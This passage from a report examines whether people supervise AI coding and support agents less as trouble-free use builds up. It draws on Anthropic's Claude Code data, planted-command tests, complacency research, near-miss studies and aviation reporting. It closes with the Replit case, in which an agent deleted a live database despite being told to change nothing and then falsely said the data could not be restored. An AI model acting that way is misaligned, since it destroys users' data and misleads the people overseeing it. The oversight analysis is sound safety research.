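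Britain's experience with other AI pilots also shows how an organization can come to favor starting with larger projects. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that scaling up individual pilots was slow and took a lot of resources, and that departments often duplicated each other's work. The government is now moving to fewer, larger projects. This may well be more efficient, but more will be at stake in each project when something first goes wrong.

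None of these organizations began with an obviously trivial system. BNY and the FDA kept their first tools internal, and BNY also limited what each agent could access, but both started close to their central work. These cases show that an organization can sincerely call its rollout gradual without having gone through a low-stakes stage. Three or four well-publicized cases can't show what most organizations do, particularly since organizations rarely publicize agents that handle minor tasks such as tidying a shared calendar.

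### When the first system is the company's own code

At a company that builds AI models, an agent that works on the code may be working on the product, the tools for testing it or the safeguards around it. Such a company has hardly any low-stakes programming to give agents first, unless it limits them to throwaway experiments.

Anthropic had its own staff use Claude Code for difficult work. From August to December 2025, according to Anthropic's internal data, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether the agent had succeeded. By 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service.

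Unlike most of its customers, an AI developer has engineers who know the model well, can test its code, and can change the agent itself when it misbehaves. The developer also has a commercial reason to show that its product can handle serious work. A retailer that copies the developer's settings gives its agent the same access without having that expertise, so the developer's good results would be weak evidence that the retailer is safe.

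The usual worry that lax habits will spread from minor systems to critical ones mostly doesn't apply to a company that started with critical ones, though it could still become lax there. Anthropic's drop from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 could mean that Claude needed less help or that people were checking its work less closely. The doubled success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining mistakes anyone noticed.

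## Whether people check agents less as trouble-free use builds up

The drop in interventions among Anthropic's own engineers is ambiguous, as is most evidence about supervision, because software can record how often people approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions but not how carefully they think about them. The evidence comes mostly from coding agents. It is fairly clear that heavier users give up step-by-step approval more often, but less clear that they were checking carefully before.

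### Auto-approve and interruptions

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

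The argument that intervention can replace approval relies heavily on these two trends. Anthropic interprets them to mean that new users rarely interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users step in when something goes wrong.

But people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Even a correction may have nothing to do with safety, as when a user wants dates in a different format. So the 9% figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

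Averages can also hide people who have stopped supervising. Suppose 60 of 100 experienced users still approve every step and interrupt in 15% of turns, while the other 40 auto-approve everything and never interrupt. If they all take the same number of turns, the average interruption rate is 9%, the same as if all 100 were moderately watchful.

At least five explanations fit the two trends, and several could be true at once:

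| Explanation | How it could produce the trends | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled monitoring | Users learn where the agent goes wrong and watch for it | Experienced users catch more known mistakes than new ones do |
| Habituation | Users stop reading requests that have never mattered | The same people catch fewer mistakes over time on similar work |
| Changed settings | Claude Code asked for approval by default, and people who always wanted more freedom found the setting | People switch once, however well the agent has performed |
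| Different tasks | Users move on to long jobs that are tedious to approve and need more correction | The trends disappear when the tasks are alike |
| Careful users leaving | People who dislike giving up control stop using the agent | Those who stay don't change their habits |

The last explanation doesn't require anyone to change their behavior. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 50 of the other 80 quit, the share who auto-approve doubles to 40%. Some effect of this kind is plausible in Anthropic's data, which cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

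Changes in who uses the tool can affect other measures too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median stayed around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users may have been trusting Claude more. From mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects it fell because new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

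On Anthropic's public interface, humans are less involved in complex tool calls. This best fits the explanation about different tasks, because Anthropic can't see how long anyone there has been using an agent.

### Approving requests and rejecting plans

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The increase could mean that people were reading the requests less closely, but newer models may also have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

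Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes. People who had stopped paying attention altogether would approve the plans too, so users seem to save their attention for decisions they have an opinion on. This can be a sensible use of time, but a plan to clean up old test data may look fine and still lead to a command that deletes the wrong database. Many rejections may also reflect a preference for another approach, with no danger involved.

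Many people have also set Claude to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A broad rule written out of impatience stays in force afterward, so Claude will not ask before running a later dangerous command, even though the user might have read that request carefully.

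### How developers say they check

Interviews help explain where the attention goes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The interviewers let participants explain what oversight meant to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

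The developers put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. Two said that correcting an agent midway was inefficient or unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users replace approval with skilled monitoring. But the researchers think these developers watched so little because they mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, so people may watch more closely when an agent runs for forty minutes.

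For reviewing finished work, the developers described four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

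Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, and one participant said people must take full responsibility for reviewing them. It is much less reasonable if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding could affect both. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the most dangerous shortcut, since people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, but two models can make the same mistake.

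Developers also checked more when more was at stake. One who builds prototypes was happy to let the agent "run wild", while another whose code had to fit into a larger system said, "I read every single line." If this is typical, average supervision at a company could fall because its staff are building more prototypes, even if they check important code as carefully as ever.

Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts mainly to the difficulty of the work. Agents write a lot of code, it is harder to understand than one's own, and each correction can mean reviewing everything again. This workload could reduce checking even if the agent failed often, which makes it a different cause from the usual worry, that a good record makes people complacent. A company with a workload problem would do better to give reviewers less to read than to remind them to be careful. One round of interviews can't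 separate the two causes, because it doesn't show how anyone's habits changed.

### Dangerous commands that testers approved

Anthropic measured checking more directly by planting a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

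Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, in which software judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have blocked 943, which would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

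The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that repeated harmless requests weaken checking. But part of the drop could be because testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request more often than careful ones do. The drop also concerns tiredness or boredom within one session, and an inattentive person may be attentive again the next morning.

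Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had seen many harmless ones, so a long good record can't explain most of the failure. The early figure matters more than the decline because approval was already a weak control at the start.

People may well be more careful with their own work than the testers were, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and were probably paid whether or not they read the requests. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approval works badly, because it published the experiment to support making auto mode the default.

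Its figures from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. New users on those plans may therefore never form the habit of approving each step. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but someone who has never practiced on minor changes may not be good at this.

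### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

Psychologists studied complacency about automation long before AI agents. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who supervise automated systems. The experiments showed that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

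In one of the best-known experiments, from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the engine was their only task, the problem largely disappeared. A supervisor who answers customers while monitoring the ticket agent is at greater risk of missing its errors than one who only monitors it, particularly if the agent consistently performs well.

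People are more likely to miss mistakes when mistakes are rare, even if they are looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial baggage scans for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers, who were less likely to notice road hazards once these became rare.

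The tendency to miss more when problems are rare probably applies both to approving requests and to watching an agent live. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a scan stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. A permission request does too. Older research on vigilance also found that people miss more when signals are rare, and it used brief signals, which are closer to an agent's activity feed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is a long time to watch for rare problems.

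Fewer mistakes can get through even when the miss rate rises. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 scans that contained 500, but only three in 1,000 scans that contained ten. If an agent improves enough, its supervisor can likewise become less attentive and still let fewer mistakes through. The company is better off as long as each mistake does about as much harm as before. That may change if the company gives the agent wider access because of its good record, since three wrong refunds can do more harm than 35 misplaced tickets.

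Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early work suggested that people become too ready to answer that nothing is there, while *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses to lapses of attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, and it also produced more false alarms.

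Another approach is to use software filters, which can make dangerous requests less rare among those a person sees. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves every action sees a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. If a filter passes on only ten of those 1,000 actions, including the dangerous one, the rate is 10%. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatically reviewed mode interrupt the user. With a filter, the person may read each request more carefully, but will never see a dangerous action that the filter wrongly classifies as safe.

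Reviewers' standards can slip as well as their attention. In experiments published by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman in 2009, participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the exaggeration grew gradually than when it appeared all at once. They looked at every estimate, but their idea of an acceptable one seems to have shifted, much as NASA's limit on O-ring damage did. The finding would suggest that a company is more likely to notice an agent that suddenly starts opening fifty unnecessary customer records than one that opens a few more each week. But it needs independent confirmation, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in other papers of hers. She denies the misconduct.

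### Supervision at Uber

Supervision of Uber's self-driving test cars weakened at several levels before the fatal 2018 crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber originally put two people in each car, one ready to take over and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after a new tablet made the notes easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice lapses in attention.

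About five months later, the operator in Tempe streamed a television show for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight as the car passed the place where it would later crash. The operator looked up about one second before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

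Uber's records showed that she had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. But investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched her videos before the crash. Her clean record was therefore weak evidence that she was working safely, just as a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that a pilot deployment is safe when nobody monitors it.

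Uber had also made the car depend more on its operator. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held off braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17.

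The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The operator knew the route well, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But she was streaming a show, which was a deliberate breach of the rules as well as a lapse of attention. Showing that her attention had faded would require footage of earlier trips in which she watched the road more closely. Uber also gave an operational reason for removing the second person, and didn't cite a good safety record. The crash is therefore strong evidence that weak supervision can kill, but weaker evidence that trouble-free driving caused the weak supervision.

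When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The camera measured attention directly, and a company using agents could do something similar by recording whether a reviewer opened a file before approving a change to it, although a reviewer can open a file without understanding it.

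### Comparing new and experienced supervisors

Anthropic's experiment used a suitable method, but it compared early and late requests within a session. To find out whether months of trouble-free use weaken checking, a company would have to plant known mistakes in people's real work and compare how many new and experienced users catch. For the ticket agent, it could prepare replies that contain another customer's address, along with less serious mistakes such as a ticket sent to the wrong team. The test would work roughly as follows:

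1. The company tells staff that it sometimes tests reviews, without saying when or how.
2. Software shows a planted mistake at a random time and prevents it from having any effect, even if the reviewer approves it.
3. Each reviewer sees comparable mistakes in the first weeks and again months later.
4. The company counts false alarms as well as catches, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake.
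5. It keeps testing people who turn on auto-approve, by planting mistakes in finished work, and records who stops using the agent.

Following the same people over time would help distinguish users checking agents less from careful users leaving. Using comparable mistakes would reduce the effect of harder tasks on the results.

If new users catch 60% of planted mistakes and experienced users catch 45%, the test would need about 170 people in each group, each given one planted mistake, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A company with only twenty reviewers could collect more data by giving each of them many planted mistakes. But mistakes would then be less rare and people would learn to look for them, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than in ordinary work.

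The evidence from medicine is discouraging about using that side effect to keep reviewers alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan.

If experienced users catch fewer of the same mistakes than less experienced users do, the company should worry about habituation and about whether it carries over to serious warnings. If they catch more while approving fewer steps, they have probably learned to supervise better. If both groups catch only about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, supervision was weak from the start.

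## Whether harmless failures teach caution or confidence

Even a supervisor who approves almost everything will learn of some failures when a customer complains or a colleague receives the wrong ticket. If those failures made people more careful, a careless start would partly correct itself. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from research on spacecraft, airlines, hurricanes and mines, and it suggests that harmless failures tend to reassure people unless the danger is obvious.

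### Judging a lucky escape

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the outcome differed. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, and others that the spacecraft was lost.

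Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft. People at NASA made this mistake too, although the agency had lost two shuttles after years of warning signs. A company that judged its team leaders this way would give the same review to a leader whose agent never leaked a customer's record and a leader whose agent leaked one to someone who happened to delete it unread.

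In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option, such as stopping a Mars rover or driving on despite a forecast dust storm. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more likely to take the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of damage. Lowering it could have been sensible, since a rover that has survived several storms may be sturdier than its designers thought. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association, such as remembering that the last storm ended well, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, a support manager could write the same failure rate in the risk register before and after a lucky escape, yet feel more comfortable approving the refund tool afterward.

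### How much reassurance is justified

A harmless failure is partly good news, because it shows that this kind of failure doesn't always do harm. But it also shows that the failure can happen, which may be worse news than people realize.

Suppose the ticket agent sends one customer's record to another during its first 300 tickets, and nothing comes of it. Beforehand, the company thought such leaks would happen either once in 1,000 tickets or once in 100,000, and that either one leak in five or one in 100 would do serious harm. It considered both possibilities equally likely in each case. A Bayesian calculation gives these results:

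| What the company should expect | Before the leak | After one harmless leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per 10,000 tickets | about 5 | about 10 |
| Share of leaks that do serious harm | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Serious harms per 10,000 tickets | 0.53 | 0.94 |

The company should worry slightly less about each leak but much more about the agent. Someone who looks only at how the leak turned out will notice the drop from 10.5% to 9.5% and miss the doubling above it.

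The result depends on how much the company already knew. If it had seen hundreds of leaks and had measured their rate well, it would learn little about the rate from one more harmless leak and would be justified in relaxing a little. A new kind of failure should therefore alarm people more than a familiar one, even if neither does harm.

Sandman (2015), a specialist in risk communication, hypothesizes that people see a near miss as a warning when they already know that the behavior often causes accidents, and otherwise as evidence that the behavior is fairly safe. If this is right, a driver who nearly crashes while texting will be frightened, but a company whose agent nearly deletes a database in its first month may be reassured because the database survived.

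### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

People can also react to the same event in opposite ways, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. They found this pattern in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

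The researchers call a reassuring near miss "resilient" and an alarming one "vulnerable." AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* points out that these terms mostly describe how people see an event, and that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat them as warnings before anything bad has happened.

Most of this evidence comes from people reading short scenarios with nothing of their own at stake. In Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, information about an earlier lucky escape made people less likely to buy flood insurance. The evidence from real hurricanes is less consistent. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two storms in 1996, Bertha and then Fran. Bertha missed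 South Carolina, and Dow and Cutter found no sign that the false alarm made people ignore the next warning. However, a hurricane warning is hard to miss and comes from an outside authority, while a company usually has to recognize its agent's near miss for itself.

Which interpretation is correct often depends on what prevented the harm. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026), in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, sort cybersecurity near misses by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether by acting or failing to act. In 2016 a Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" in a payment instruction and asked about it, which stopped thieves from taking roughly another $850 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Failing to act can also prevent harm, as when an employee believes a fraudulent email but forgets to answer it, or when an attacker's software fails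 because the victim hasn't installed the update it was written for.

The distinction between near misses stopped by a control and those that end harmlessly by luck matters for agents because both leave the same result. If the ticket agent tries to delete an archive and a filter blocks the command, the archive survives because a control worked. If the agent misspells the archive's name, the archive survives by luck, and nothing would stop a correctly spelled command the next day. Van Steen and colleagues suggest that organizations begin with near misses in which someone or something intervened, since these are easier to monitor, but the lucky ones better reveal missing controls.

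Even a near miss in which a safeguard worked can create too much confidence. Van Steen and colleagues cite research in which investors valued companies more highly after a failed ransomware attack than after no attack. The higher valuation can be reasonable, since a blocked attack is some evidence that the defenses work, but it would be less reasonable if only the last of five defenses had held.

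Reminders may be a fairly easy remedy. In three experiments, subtle reminders about accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk led both MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. A company could add a question to its incident form about what would have happened if the filter had been off. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, and people may answer the question mechanically after filling out many forms.

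### What rocket companies and airlines learned

An organization has investigators, procedures and records, so it might learn from events that would only reassure an individual. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010), the orbital launch study mentioned earlier, found that an organization's chance of a successful launch rose with the number of launches it had lost. Lessons from success faded faster than lessons from failure, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

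These failures were spectacular and hard to conceal. According to strategy+business, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews after the loss of *Columbia*, a level of scrutiny no company gives a misplaced ticket.

The launch study may not show learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual method of such studies on simulated data in which nobody learned, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning. The paper also applied improved methods to liver transplant data and found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

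Such an illusion can arise if three companies each launch three rockets and lose one by chance. Suppose the first company loses its first rocket, the second its second and the third its third. All three launches that follow a loss succeed, compared with only half of the other six. The companies' success rate seems to rise from 50% to 100% after a loss, but only because each company loses exactly one rocket, so every launch after that loss must succeed. Real companies don't have a fixed number of losses, but comparing each company's launches with its own average can create a similar bias.

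Airlines are a closer comparison for trial deployments of agents, because airlines have many near misses and few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, found that US airlines from 1990 to 2007 improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. The airlines also improved after near misses with obvious signs of serious danger, but not after near misses that looked harmless.

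The study compares each airline with its own average, so its finding about an airline's own accidents could be partly an illusion of the same kind. The findings about near misses are less affected, because a near miss isn't part of the accident count that the airline has to improve on. The bias also doesn't easily explain why airlines improved after alarming near misses but not after benign ones.

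In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Peter Madsen told The Daily Universe that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If airlines still overlook the benign ones, a company with a new support agent will probably overlook more. The agent's failures are likely to look benign because the company chose a system where mistakes do little visible damage. Starting small limits the harm from failures but may also make them easier to ignore.

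### How aviation collects small events

The aviation industry learned from a crash in December 1974 that keeping near misses private is dangerous. A TWA airliner descended too early near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

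The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such events, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 it turned the job over to NASA, which had no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
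2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, call the sender if they need more detail, and then remove the sender's identity.
3. If the danger seems urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database, where others can look for patterns.

The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, other than a crime or accident, if the person reported it within ten days. This gives people a personal reason to report, which matters most for events nobody else would have noticed.

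Someone still has to recognize which reports are important. Airlines define near misses broadly. The international definition, as Georgetown McDonough gives it, includes any occurrence other than an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". Downer's (2017) review of Carl Macrae's study *Close Calls* describes the rules of thumb that airline investigators use to interpret brief departures from normal operation. An investigator who treated every report as equally serious would learn little from them.

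Other fields have copied parts of this system. Aviation and nuclear power have long looked for early signs of accidents, while hospitals and blood banks started much later, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). In health care, near misses may be 7 to 100 times as common as events that harm a patient, yet the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) found that systems for reporting near misses were much less common than systems for reporting harmful events.

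Collecting reports of near misses isn't enough to prevent accidents; organizations also have to act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes years of near misses there before the crash. The NTSB counted more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other, including 85 when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody used these data to move the helicopter route in time.

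### The dispute over the accident pyramid

Recording small failures prevents large ones only if the two share causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at its base would also reduce the major injuries at its top.

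Minor accidents outnumber serious ones, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' statistics show some form of this pyramid. But the pyramid alone doesn't show that minor and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones may not prevent the serious ones.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same extent. Marriott, in *Triangular fallacy*, goes further, arguing that minor and major accidents have few causal links, if any, and that work on minor ones takes attention away from the risks that kill people. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, fits this criticism. An independent panel later found that BP had relied on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe, but preventing slips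 and falls had little to do with preventing explosions.

Gnoni, Marais and Saleh argue that near misses are worth learning from because a near miss has many of the same ingredients as an accident, with one or a few missing. The further the sequence of events runs before something interrupts it, the more dangerous the situation was. The BP example is consistent with this, because a slip on a wet floor is not a near miss for an explosion. Heinrich's claim was also about similar accidents, though people who later used it often dropped that condition.

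The largest test comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether less serious events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death:

| Event in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other events |
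|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01, not distinguishable from no effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01, not distinguishable from no effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the difference between the columns is probably due to mine size, since mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. Surprisingly, even apart from size, events that hurt nobody weakly predicted deaths, while most ordinary injuries did not.

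The likely reason is the kind of event that mines have to report even if nobody is hurt, which includes explosions, fires, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment. About three-quarters of the 22,140 events without injury were falls of rock from a mine's roof or face, and any of these could have killed someone standing in the wrong place. A rockfall that hits nobody leads to fewer lost working days than a sprained ankle, but it is better evidence of whether the roof will hold.

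A serious weakness of the study is that its main models adjust for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Underground coal mines have both more roof falls and more fatal hazards than gravel pits, so part of the link between minor events and deaths could exist even if no mine could have prevented a death by studying its roof falls. Yorio and Moore also did not test whether the minor and fatal events had the same causes, and earlier studies disagree on this. They conclude, with suitable caution, that fewer minor events should mean fewer deaths, but that there is no fixed ratio between the two and nobody can say how many fewer deaths to expect.

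The pyramid is therefore a poor guide for a company with an agent if it groups failures by how much harm they did. Suppose the ticket agent writes dates in the wrong format 50 times and once opens a billing record because of an instruction in a customer's message. Correcting the date format would remove 98% of the failures but almost none of the danger. The same kind of instruction could cause a fraudulent refund, and this failure did little harm only because the agent had no refund tool.

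### When a harmless failure tightens controls

Together, these studies suggest several conditions for a harmless failure to make an organization more careful, but they don't show that those conditions are sufficient. None of the studies examined agents, so the last column is a judgment about them.

| Condition | Evidence | Could an agent deployment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | Benign near misses slip past even airlines | Often, if the logs are complete and someone searches them |
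| People recognize that it was dangerous | Airlines improved only after near misses with obvious danger | Yes, if the company lists serious actions in advance |
| People know what prevented the harm | Near misses alarm people who think disaster almost happened | Better than in most fields, because staff can repeat the task |
| Reporting is safe | Pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them | Yes inside a company, with more difficulty between companies |
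| The failure has the same cause as a serious one | Rockfalls predicted deaths better than most injuries did | Only for some failures, and finding out takes work |
| Someone can change the controls | The Washington near misses didn't move the helicopter route | Yes, if that person can delay the expansion |

Listing serious actions in advance is probably the easiest of these. Mining regulators require roof falls to be reported even when no one is hurt. A company could likewise require a review whenever its agent tries to delete data, open a record it does not need or follow an instruction in a customer's message, even if the attempt fails. This would make it harder for reviewers to decide that an incident was minor because it ended well.

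The list of events that trigger a report has to stay short. Otherwise, a busy agent could generate hundreds of reports a week, and reviewers would soon approve them as routinely as they approve permission requests. Van Steen and colleagues warn that alert fatigue is already a problem for reporting in cybersecurity.

Engineers can rerun an agent's near miss more easily than one involving a rocket or airliner. After the ticket agent tries to delete an archive, they can copy the system into a test environment, switch off the filter and give the agent the same task 100 times. If it deletes the archive in 30 runs, it is hard to describe the original event as a disaster avoided. If it never does, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is still about 3% by the rule of three, and the engineers may have failed to reproduce whatever caused the first attempt. The test is most useful for failures caused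 by the agent's own mistakes, because an attacker would try different wording each time.

Sharing lessons between companies will be harder. Hundreds of companies may run agents on the same model, so a harmless failure at one could warn the others, as United's narrow escape could have warned TWA. Van Steen and colleagues describe proposals for confidential reporting of cybersecurity near misses, with anonymity and protection from liability. They note that victims may share near misses more openly than successful attacks because near misses are less embarrassing. Unlike a pilot's report about dangerous terrain, however, a report about an attack can teach attackers which message nearly worked. Model developers are well placed to receive the reports because they can correct the model for everyone, but customers may hesitate to tell a supplier about their own poor controls. A body that neither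 regulates the companies nor sells them anything could collect the reports instead, as NASA does in aviation.

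## What organizations changed after their first reported agent incidents

Agents have no established equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system, so outsiders hear about agent failures mainly from victims, suppliers and the press. Six cases that became public between July 2025 and October 2026 can be partly compared on five points: what people thought the system was, what the agent could access, what people lost, what changed afterwards, and who confirmed the account. These are the first failures the public heard about, but earlier ones may have happened.

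### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs programs from plain-language requests. He was experimenting, but the program's live database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the data anyway and told him that he couldn't get it back, but he recovered it with Replit's restore function.

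The agent developed the program on the same database that the live version used, so only Lemkin's instruction protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. Within days Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and talk. The lasting harm was small, but if Lemkin had believed the agent when it said the data couldn't be restored, he might have given up on recovering it.

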